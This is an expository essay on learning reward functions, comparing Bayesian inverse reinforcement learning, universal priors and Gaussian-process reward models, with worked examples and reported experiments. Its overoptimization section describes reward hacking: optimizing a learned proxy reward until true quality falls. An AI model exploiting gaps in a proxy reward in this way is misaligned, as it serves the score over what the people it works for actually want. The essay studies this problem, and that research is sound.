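# Gaussian-process and neural reward models as stand-ins for a universal prior over rewards

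## Background: learning a reward, and the three assumptions it rests on

A reward function gives each state, action or response a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Usually, a programmer writes the reward function and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. That works for chess, where one point for a win is enough, but it works badly for considerate driving or a helpful answer to a medical question, because nobody knows how to write the reward function. Researchers therefore watch what people do, or ask them which of two things they prefer, and infer a reward function that would explain the evidence.

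Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns a reward from watching an agent act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the environment. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control.

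Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), began by characterizing the set of reward functions under which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, since it makes every policy equally good. Nonzero rewards can be ambiguous too, as in Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, where a large reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's moves. Bajgar and colleagues note that even with unlimited demonstrations, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

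The other way to learn a reward is to ask people what they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a program performing a task. The people marked the clip they preferred, marked a tie, or declared the pair incomparable, in which case the researchers left it out of the data. Developers of language models use the same method with two written responses to one prompt instead of two clips. They fit a neural network to the judgements, and the network can then score responses that no person has seen. Such a network is a reward model, a reward function learned from data. Training a language model against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

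### Bayes' rule over reward functions

If many reward functions fit, a learner can keep all of them and weight them by plausibility. That was Ramachandran and Amir's proposal. Write $R$ for a candidate reward function and $D$ for the data, meaning the observed actions or answers. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior, the weight $R$ has before any data come in. The hypothesis class is the set of reward functions the learner can represent, and a function outside it effectively has zero weight. $P(D\mid R)$ is the observation model, the probability that a person whose true reward is $R$ would act or answer as recorded in $D$. $P(D)$ only rescales the result so that the weights sum to one. The posterior is $P(R\mid D)$, the weight $R$ has given the data.

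For actions, the usual observation model describes a noisy maximizer. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Ramachandran and Amir make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of this value:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

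$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At $\beta=0$ the person acts at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best action. With $\beta=1$, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The model also assumes that the person is trying to maximize $R$, doesn't explore for its own sake, and follows the same policy throughout. Each action then counts as separate evidence, so the learner can multiply the actions' probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues still use this formula nineteen years later.

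For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds it from a positive strength $p_i$ for each item: a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p_i=e^{r_i}$ turns the strengths into rewards:

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by about 2.2, the option with the higher reward has a 90 per cent chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

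*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as a person choosing from a set of options with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\cdot\text{reward}}$. In a comparison the set has two options, while in a demonstration it contains every course of action the person could have taken. Switching a robot off also fits this model, as a choice between that and letting the robot carry on.

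Under the Bradley-Terry rule, predicted preferences depend only on differences in reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves these predictions unchanged. So no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine how good the responses to one prompt are relative to those for another. The same text treats the rule as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss to minimize.

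Calculating a full posterior over reward functions takes a lot of computation, and Jeon and colleagues describe the exact calculation as often intractable. Many researchers instead use the single reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. It was only in August 2026 that Bajgar and colleagues reported the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, on two Atari games.

A learner that has a posterior over rewards can often act on its mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, which averages each state's reward over all hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability. The proof works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. So even a Bayesian learner of this kind ends up optimizing one reward function.

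Ramachandran and Amir tried several priors, each based on a guess about the task. A uniform distribution between fixed bounds suits someone who knows nothing else about the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplace distribution around zero suits problems where most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends suits planning problems with a few valuable goals. For an adventure game about hunting treasure in a dungeon, they used the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, because neighbouring states in the game tend to have related rewards. All of these are priors over a table with one number for each state, and such a table is unworkable for rewards over every possible paragraph of English.

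### The universal prior

The most ambitious alternative is a universal prior, an idea that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict sequences of symbols without first choosing a narrow model of them. To apply it to rewards, we fix a general-purpose programming language and treat every program in it that computes a reward function as a hypothesis. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most one as long as no valid program is the beginning of another. A reward function whose shortest program has 10 bits starts at roughly one in a thousand, and one that needs 40 bits starts at roughly one in a trillion.

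A universal prior attracts people who fear leaving out the true reward. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Anyone who suspects that human preferences are stranger than any hand-built class will therefore want to exclude nothing. This worry comes up in the discussion under Abram Demski's essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), whose title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One participant wants a set of candidate utility functions "massive enough that we're confident we didn't miss anything", and the set of all computable functions would be a good start.

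A learner that predicts by averaging its hypotheses according to their weights also has a guarantee, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the short proof. Each prediction is scored by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The learner's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log w(i)$, where $w(i)$ is the prior weight, on any data and over any length of time. This holds because the average includes $w(i)$ times the probability from hypothesis $i$, so it can never fall below that product. A reward function combined with an observation model predicts human answers, so the bound applies to it too. If a reward has a weight of $2^{-40}$, the learner's total loss exceeds the loss from predicting with that reward alone by at most 40 bits.

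Nobody can run such a learner. Sterkenburg explains why with a diagonal argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam first used in 1963. Suppose a program could learn every computable sequence of yes-or-no answers, so that its probabilities eventually settled on the right answer each time. A second program could then run the first at each step and output an answer to which the first gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program never settles on it, which contradicts the assumption that it can learn every such sequence.

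Listing the reward hypotheses is already a problem, because some programs run forever without returning a number and no general procedure can weed them out. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin found a version of the prior that includes these programs, but its predictions can be computed only as the limit of an endless calculation, and each new estimate may be no better than the last. The prior's weights also depend on the choice of programming language, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.

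### Containing the true reward, and finding it

Calling a class of rewards "expressive" can mean that it contains the true reward, which Demski's essay calls realizability, a term from statistics. It can also mean that the true reward has enough prior weight to be identified from a realistic amount of data. A universal prior includes the true reward if that reward is computable, but does not guarantee that it has enough weight.

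Suppose the true reward has a prior weight of $2^{-40}$ and a simpler rival has $2^{-10}$. The rival starts 30 bits ahead, or about a billion to one. Now a person answers comparisons. On each informative one, the true reward gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the rival scores the two responses equally and gives each answer 0.5. When the person gives the likelier answer, the true reward gains $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, about 0.85 bits. When the person gives the unlikely one, it loses $\log_2(0.5/0.1)$, about 2.32 bits. If the person really does answer in those proportions, the expected gain per comparison is

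$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

and about 57 comparisons close the 30-bit gap. Luck shifts the number: the standard deviation after 57 comparisons is about 7 bits, so needing a dozen more or a dozen fewer would be unremarkable. A further dozen typically puts the true reward ahead by about 99 to 1.

Evidence accumulates by multiplication, so good questions can overcome even a severe handicap in the prior with relatively few answers. A handicap of a billion to one takes 57 questions, which one annotator can answer in an afternoon.

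A comparison is informative only if the two rewards imply different probabilities for its answer. Otherwise, the answer multiplies both weights by the same amount, and the gap stays at 30 bits however many such comparisons the learner sees. If one comparison in a hundred is informative, the learner needs about 5,700 comparisons in total to close the gap. If none is, because the rewards differ only on responses that nobody has thought to compare, the gap never closes.

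Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a goal and may cross or avoid a rug. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. That answer rules out every reward in which crossing the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, because both paths reach it. Sterkenburg's bound does not prevent this problem, because it limits only the errors in predicting answers to the questions that someone asked. A learner can predict those answers well and still assign absurd rewards elsewhere.

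Demski argues that when the learner acts, a hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the learner trades it off against other hypotheses, but does not guarantee it any share of the outcome. On a first-pass analysis, a true utility function with less than half the total weight may be ignored entirely, because some outcome may score so well on the others that the learner accepts the worst result for the true one. Demski expects better in practice, since hypotheses that gained weight from the same evidence should overlap a good deal. The essay leaves open how much they overlap under heavy optimization.

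### Where the learner can go wrong

Bayes' rule is a theorem, so when the posterior is badly off, the fault lies in the class, the prior weights, the observation model or the data. Too little data can be fixed by collecting more. The other three are assumptions, and statisticians call a mismatch between any of them and the truth misspecification. The effect of more data depends heavily on which assumption is wrong.

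If the class leaves out the true reward, no amount of evidence can add it. Demski notes that beliefs may then never converge and can keep oscillating as evidence comes in. If the class contains the true reward but the prior favours a rival, enough evidence corrects the error, as in the example above, provided that some comparisons distinguish the two.

A wrong observation model is more harmful, because more data can make the result worse. Suppose the person in the example is noisier than the learner assumes, and chooses the better response only 60 per cent of the time where the true reward predicts 90. The true reward then loses about 0.42 bits to the rival on an average comparison, and the learner grows more confident that the person is indifferent. Giving the true reward a generous prior weight would only delay this. For the true reward to gain on the rival, the person would have to choose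 the better response more than about 73 per cent of the time.

A wider class of reward functions would solve the problem in this particular case, because it would include a copy of the true reward with all its gaps shrunk, which would match the 60 per cent and still rank every response correctly. A wider class would not help if the annotators' mistakes leaned in one direction, say towards responses that sound confident. The reward function that best predicts their choices would then give higher reward to responses that sound confident, and a broad enough class will contain that function.

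### Proxy, gold and overoptimization

An error in a learned reward can be harmless until something optimizes that reward. The literature on this problem distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the learned score that the optimizer increases, from the gold reward, which stands for the true objective and is not observed in real use. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the gold reward as one that encodes human preferences and "is never observed".

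Experimenters who want to measure the gap therefore need a substitute for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels. They could then score any response with both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

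The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n: draw $n$ responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger $n$ means harder optimization. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In either case, researchers usually report the amount of optimization as a KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy $\pi$ has moved from the policy $\pi_0$ it started from. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$,

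$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If a policy always gives one response that the starting policy gave one time in a thousand, its divergence is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which gives about 6 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n=60{,}000$. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does.

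Optimizing the proxy reward at first raises the gold reward too. Overoptimization is the regime in which further optimization of the proxy lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found it with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

The prior also ought to matter most under strong optimization, which moves a policy towards responses that the starting policy seldom gave and that people have rarely or never compared. The *AISC team report* (2023), from participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that the best actions usually lie away from the regions where the designers have plenty of data, so the agent relies heavily on prior information. In those regions, the score depends on whatever made the learner choose one reward function over the others that fit the comparisons equally well. Under a universal prior, that would be a preference for short programs. No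 one can compute with a universal prior, which raises the questions of what replaces it in practice and how anyone would know if the replacement is wrong.

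## The case for an explicit prior: Gaussian processes over rewards

The most direct replacement for a universal prior is a prior simple enough to compute with. When rewards depend on a few measurable features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the next vehicle, researchers have often used a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a probability distribution over functions, and its assumptions can be written in one line of algebra.

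The assumptions of a Gaussian process are explicit in its formula, so anyone can examine and dispute them, which is hard to do with a neural network. A Gaussian process has no fixed number of parameters, so the learned reward can become more complex as data come in. Each predicted reward also has a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is given the data. A cautious planner could use the variance to avoid unfamiliar states, but the best-known method for learning rewards with Gaussian processes discards it.

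### A distribution over functions

Ramachandran and Amir put their priors on a table with one number per state. A Gaussian process covers functions of the state's features instead, so it also applies to states that nobody has listed. Its defining property is that the rewards at any finite set of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have a joint Gaussian distribution:

$$\big(r(x_1),\dots,r(x_n)\big)\sim\mathcal N(m,K),\qquad K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$$

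The vector $m$ holds the mean rewards, which reward learners usually set to zero. The function $k$ is the kernel. It gives the covariance of the rewards at two inputs, meaning how strongly they vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x')=v\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the reward at any one input before observing data, and $\ell$ is the length over which rewards stay similar. With both set to 1, the correlation between the rewards at two inputs is 0.995 at a distance of 0.1, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

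Now suppose we know the rewards $u$ at some inputs. The reward at a new input $x$ then has a Gaussian distribution with

$$\text{mean}=k_x^{\top}K^{-1}u,\qquad\text{variance}=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}K^{-1}k_x$$

where $k_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the known inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel, the mean is a sum of bumps, one centred on each known input. A linear reward with ten features has ten adjustable numbers however much data there is, while a GP fitted to a thousand known rewards has a thousand bumps.

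In reward learning, though, the data are actions or comparisons, so the learner has to infer $u$ too.

### GPIRL, step by step

The standard way to learn a Gaussian-process reward from demonstrations is GPIRL (Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning), from Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). Its inputs are the demonstrations, a model of the environment, and the features of each state.

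Its observation model is the maximum entropy (MaxEnt) model, which is close to Ramachandran and Amir's noisy maximizer but also treats the person's later choices as noisy. The probability of an action is $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$, where $Q$ is again the expected total reward after the action and $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. The log-likelihood of the behaviour is the sum of $Q-V$ over all the recorded actions.

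A learner could maximize that sum directly, with one free reward per state, but Levine and colleagues point out that the resulting reward is unlikely to have meaningful structure or carry over to new environments. Earlier methods added structure by making the reward a weighted sum of features, while GPIRL uses a Gaussian process.

To keep the calculation manageable, GPIRL stores reward values only at a limited set of states, called the inducing points. Levine and colleagues chose every state that the demonstrations visit and added random states up to a fixed number. The GP uses the unknown rewards at these points, $u$, to predict the rewards everywhere else.

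The kernel has one learned weight for each feature $d$:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=v\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_d\lambda_d\,(x_{i,d}-x_{j,d})^2\Big)$$

A weight $\lambda_d$ corresponds to a length of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_d}$. States that differ in a feature with a large weight can have quite different rewards, while a feature with zero weight has no effect on the reward. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination because fitting the weights determines which features matter.

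GPIRL then searches for the rewards $u$ and kernel settings $\theta$ that maximize the behaviour's log-likelihood plus the GP's:

$$\log P\big(D\mid r=K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u\big)\;-\;\tfrac12u^{\top}K_{uu}^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|\;+\;\log P(\theta)$$

The equation holds up to a constant. $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points, and $K_{ru}$ those between all states and the inducing points. The first term favors a good fit to the demonstrations. The second penalizes values of $u$ that are unlikely under the kernel, such as very different rewards at nearly identical states. The third penalizes flexible kernels, because a kernel that allows many functions has to give each one less probability.

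The first term is approximate. Given $u$, the GP gives a distribution over the rewards at the other states, and the exact objective would average the behaviour's likelihood over that distribution. This integral has no closed form, so GPIRL sets the distribution's variance to zero and uses its mean, $K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u$, as the reward. Levine and colleagues defend this by saying that they would use the mean anyway to predict rewards in a new environment.

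Without the last term, $\log P(\theta)$, the best-scoring answer would be a reward of zero everywhere. With a single inducing point, the second and third terms reduce to $-u^2/2v-\tfrac12\log v$. If $u$ is zero, this expression grows without limit as $v$ shrinks, while the rest of the objective stays finite. GPIRL prevents this by adding $-\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2})$, which for one point is $-1/2v^2$. With $u=0$ the total then peaks at $v=\sqrt2$, so the added term also encodes a rough guess about how much rewards vary. A second penalty, $\sum_d\log(\lambda_d+1)$, pushes the feature weights towards zero so that only a few features stay relevant.

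The slowest step is inverting $K_{uu}$, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points and is repeated at every step of the search. On a grid of 1,024 states, using 128 inducing points instead of all the states makes the inversion about 500 times faster. The search can also get stuck because the objective has several peaks when the kernel settings are free. Levine and colleagues restarted it from random positions to lower that risk.

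### What GPIRL recovered

Levine and colleagues tested the method on objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of one with outer colour 2. The reward is negative if only the first condition holds, and zero otherwise. Inner colours are distractors. An agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30 per cent of its actions move it in a random direction.

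The learner saw between 4 and 128 example paths of length 8 from a simulated noisy expert. The researchers then computed the best policy for the learned reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the best possible policy. They ran this test on the original grid and on four new ones with the objects in different places, repeating each test eight times.

With 16 or more examples, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true one, including on new grids. Performance also held up when the researchers raised the number of colours from 2 to 12, which adds irrelevant features. Two other methods, MaxEnt with a linear reward and FIRL, did worse throughout. The linear reward cannot represent "near colour 1 and also near colour 2". FIRL, an earlier method by the same three researchers, builds new features out of logical combinations. It assumes the expert is optimal, and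 it learned an overcomplicated reward that made the expert's mistakes look deliberate.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh later reran a 32-by-32 objectworld experiment. The table gives the average loss of true reward they reported for three of their methods, by number of demonstrations.

| Method | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
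| Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL | 14.72 | 15.25 | 12.52 | 12.91 |
| MaxEnt, linear reward | 18.33 | 15.68 | 13.79 | 13.70 |

With 64 times as much data, GPIRL's loss fell by a factor of eight, while MaxEnt's fell by a quarter. Nearly all of MaxEnt's drop came in the first 160 demonstrations. Its linear reward class doesn't contain the true reward, so the learner converges to the best linear approximation, and more data doesn't improve it further.

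Levine and colleagues ran their second test on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic, and its target behaviour was to drive as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. On the original highways with discrete features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the older methods, but on new highways it did much better. The older methods had produced rewards that explained the demonstrations using the wrong features, and those rewards failed once the traffic changed.

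Human demonstrations gave similar results to simulated ones, which suggests that the MaxEnt model describes human driving errors fairly well. But the people were following a rule set by the researchers, and the features already included the distance to the nearest police vehicle, so the test doesn't show whether the method could discover an unknown preference from features that weren't chosen with the answer in mind. Levine and colleagues also say that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that MaxEnt should perform comparably when good linear features are available.

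Levine and Koltun (2012) measured this trade-off in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. When they gave the learner a grid of features that could add up to the true reward, the linear version needed fewer examples than the GP version. When they gave it only the position of a robot arm's tip, only the GP version learned the reward. They also fitted GP rewards to recordings of people driving in three styles. The reward learned from aggressive drivers produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the drivers themselves. The match was looser for tailgaters, with 97.5 km/h for the learned reward and 115.3 for the drivers.

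### Learning from comparisons, and choosing what to ask

GPs handle comparisons too. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave each item a hidden utility, put a GP prior on the utilities, and made the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\Phi\left(\frac{f(a)-f(b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $\sigma$ is the noise in the person's judgement. The curve has nearly the same shape as the Bradley-Terry rule.

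The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so they used the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and then fits a Gaussian around that peak with matching curvature. Finding the peak is a convex problem once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, so the search can't get stuck at a false peak. They chose the kernel's settings by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of all the observed answers after averaging over utilities.

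Unlike GPIRL, this method uses the variance when predicting preferences. Suppose the mean utilities of two items differ by 2 and the judgement noise has a variance of 1. If the utilities are known exactly, the predicted chance of preferring the better item is $\Phi(2)$, or 98 per cent. If uncertainty about the difference adds a variance of 3, the prediction falls to $\Phi(1)$, or 84 per cent.

Chu and Ghahramani's method had significantly lower error than a support vector machine on three of five benchmark datasets. For example, its error was 12.1 per cent against 15.3 on predicting which of two computers is faster. Using a separate weight for each feature means there are more kernel settings to learn. It reduced the error on Boston house prices from 12.9 to 10.4 per cent, but raised it from 14.4 to 16.6 per cent on a small set of chemical compounds with 100 training pairs and 27 features.

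Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, applied this approach to demonstrations. They assumed that the person preferred each observed action to the alternatives they passed up, and they used a separate GP for each action. In a simulation of an underpowered car escaping from a valley, they showed the learner the right action in only half of the states, but its policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

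The best use of the variance so far is in deciding what to ask. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had a robot choose its own comparisons by maximizing

$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb E_f\big[H(\text{answer}\mid f)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits and $f$ is a possible reward function. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be torn even if the learner knew $f$. So a pair that the learner already knows to be equally good scores zero, since a coin-flip answer is worthless, while a pair in which either option might turn out far better can score close to one bit.

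Ten people tested the method by teaching a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot and didn't know where the targets were. After 15 comparisons, the GP with chosen questions predicted 74 per cent of answers in a held-out set. A GP with random questions and a linear reward with chosen questions each predicted 62 per cent. The participants then rated each method's best shot out of 9, and the averages were 6.9, 5.1 and 3.4 in that order. The linear reward did badly because its maximum always lies at an extreme of speed or angle, so it can't favour a target in the middle. Each person answered only five test questions, so the accuracy figures are rough, but the GP with chosen questions also received the highest ratings.

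The openness of the approach has also helped researchers find its faults. Chu and Ghahramani assume that a single utility ranks all items. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* challenges that assumption and generalizes the model to people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell similar options apart and to several conflicting utilities at once. Each change is a different formula for the kernel or the likelihood, which others can inspect.

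### What the kernel takes for granted

Suppose there is one feature $x$, the kernel is squared-exponential with length 1 and variance 1, and we know that the reward at $x=0$ is exactly 2. The formulas above then give a mean of $2e^{-x^2/2}$ and a variance of $1-e^{-x^2}$.

| Distance from the known reward | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

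At a distance of 3, the observation has almost no influence, and the learner's prediction returns to the prior, with mean zero and variance one. This is sensible behaviour and the main reason people trust GPs away from the data, but the zero mean is still a guess. If the known reward had been −2, the mean at a distance of 3 would be −0.02, and a planner that maximized the mean would leave familiar states for ones where the learner has no data. Demonstrations can't determine where zero should lie, because in a task without a fixed end, adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The GP term tends to centre the inferred rewards on zero, so an unfamiliar state is treated as roughly average.

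The formula for the variance doesn't include the observed reward. If the reward had been 20 instead of 2, putting it twenty standard deviations from what the prior predicts, the variance at a distance of 1 would still be 0.63. For a fixed kernel, the variance measures distance from the data and doesn't show when the kernel is wrong.

That matters most for features with a weight of zero. Changing such a feature doesn't change the kernel, so the mean stays at 2 and the variance at 0, however large the change. Suppose none of the highway demonstrations had included a police vehicle. The sparsity penalty would push down the weight on distance to the police, and nothing in the demonstrations would push it up. If the weight reached zero, the learner would predict with no uncertainty that speeding past a patrol car is as good as speeding anywhere else.

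In principle, averaging over the weights fixes this. Suppose the data make weights of 0 and 1 equally likely. At a distance of 3, a weight of 0 gives a mean of 2 with no variance, and a weight of 1 gives a mean of 0.02 with a variance of 1. The mixture has a mean of 1.01 and a variance of about 1.48, which is more than the prior variance and accurately reflects what the learner knows. Chu and Ghahramani say that a full Bayesian treatment would integrate over the kernel's settings, but that the computation might be prohibitive. Like Levine and colleagues, they used the single best setting instead.

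### Three objections, and how well the repairs work

The easiest objection to GPIRL is that it produces a single reward function with no error bars, even though its selling point is uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimizing expected loss needs only the posterior mean reward, but their theorem doesn't cover GPIRL's estimate. Their mean averages over every hypothesis, while GPIRL's is the mean given one best guess for $u$ and one best kernel. Levine and colleagues mention that the variance could be used to build a "conservative" policy that avoids uncertain regions, or to show the expert where more demonstrations would help, but leave both to future work. Work by Chu and Ghahramani and by Bıyık and colleagues shows that the variance is usable, at least with a fixed kernel and few features.

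A more basic problem is that a squared-exponential kernel has the same length scale everywhere, so it suits rewards that change at a steady pace. Objectworld's reward is flat over wide areas and then jumps at a distance of three cells. Levine and colleagues therefore passed each feature through an S-shaped curve before applying the kernel. If the curve is centred on 3 with a scale of 0.2, distances of 2.5 and 3.5 become 0.08 and 0.92, while 10 and 20 both become 1.00 to two decimals. The modelled reward can then jump at 3 and stay flat beyond it. They used this version in all their tests with continuous features. But it allows only one sharp region per feature. It also makes the search more likely to get stuck, because once a curve is steep in the wrong place, moving it barely changes the objective.

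I give the most weight to the third objection, which concerns features. The kernel measures similarity by distance between feature values, so someone has to choose features that put states close together only if they deserve similar rewards. Levine and Koltun concede that their GP version "still relies on features to generalize the reward" to unseen states. Bıyık and colleagues say that their method makes features easier to design but doesn't remove the need to design them, and that the computation becomes heavy when there are many features.

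Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, tried to learn the features as well. They stacked two layers of GPs, the first mapping the given features to hidden ones and the second mapping the hidden features to rewards. They trained both layers together on the demonstrations, so that states with similar rewards could move close together in the hidden space.

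Their hardest test was binary world, a grid in which every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colours of those nine cells. Changing one colour in a neighbourhood with four blue cells always changes the reward, to −1 for five of the nine possible changes and to 0 for the other four. Such a state's nearest neighbours in feature space therefore all have a different reward, while a state that differs in eight of the nine colours can have the same one.

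Ordinary GPIRL performed adequately on the grid used for demonstrations but transferred poorly to new grids. The deep GP did significantly better on the new grids, and a plot of its hidden features showed the three reward levels in separate clusters. It also beat GPIRL on objectworld, and on the highway it had the lowest probability of speeding near the police. This is good evidence that learned features can compensate for a GP's poor inputs, at least in small simulated worlds. The deep GP was worse in the other two respects. Prediction with the full posterior required too much computation, so Jin and colleagues also used point estimates. Its assumptions are also harder to identify, because what counts as similar now depends on a hidden layer fitted to the data.

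More data doesn't help with any of these problems if it comes from the wrong places. Lee and colleagues point out that experts spend their time where rewards are high, so their demonstrations include almost nothing from low-reward regions. A good driver, for example, seldom shows how to recover from heading off the road. Lee and colleagues therefore added bad demonstrations and used a kernel that gives the rewards behind good and bad demonstrations exactly opposite correlations. Their method had a loss of 0.12 with 160 demonstrations, 30 per cent of them bad, while GPIRL had a loss of 0.17 with 320 good ones.

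### Universal kernels and prior weight

A GP might seem to come close to covering every possible reward, as a universal prior is meant to. *Universal Kernels* (Micchelli, Xu and Zhang, 2006) gives the conditions under which a kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes on a closed and bounded region. The squared-exponential kernel meets these conditions, so sums of its bumps can approximate any continuous reward on such a region.

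Most continuous functions still get very little prior weight. For two inputs 0.1 apart, with the length scale and variance both 1, the difference between their rewards has a prior standard deviation of about 0.1. A difference of 2 or more is at least twenty standard deviations out and has a probability of about $2\times10^{-89}$.

Evidence can overcome this, but slowly. Suppose a person compares those two inputs repeatedly and prefers the same one nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that implies a difference of about 2.2, but after 590 comparisons the most probable difference is still only 1. With a length of 0.05, which assumes that rewards change more quickly, four comparisons would be enough to reach 1. But then knowing the reward exactly at one point would give the learner almost no information about a point 0.15 away, so it would need data nearly everywhere, even if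 rewards actually change slowly.

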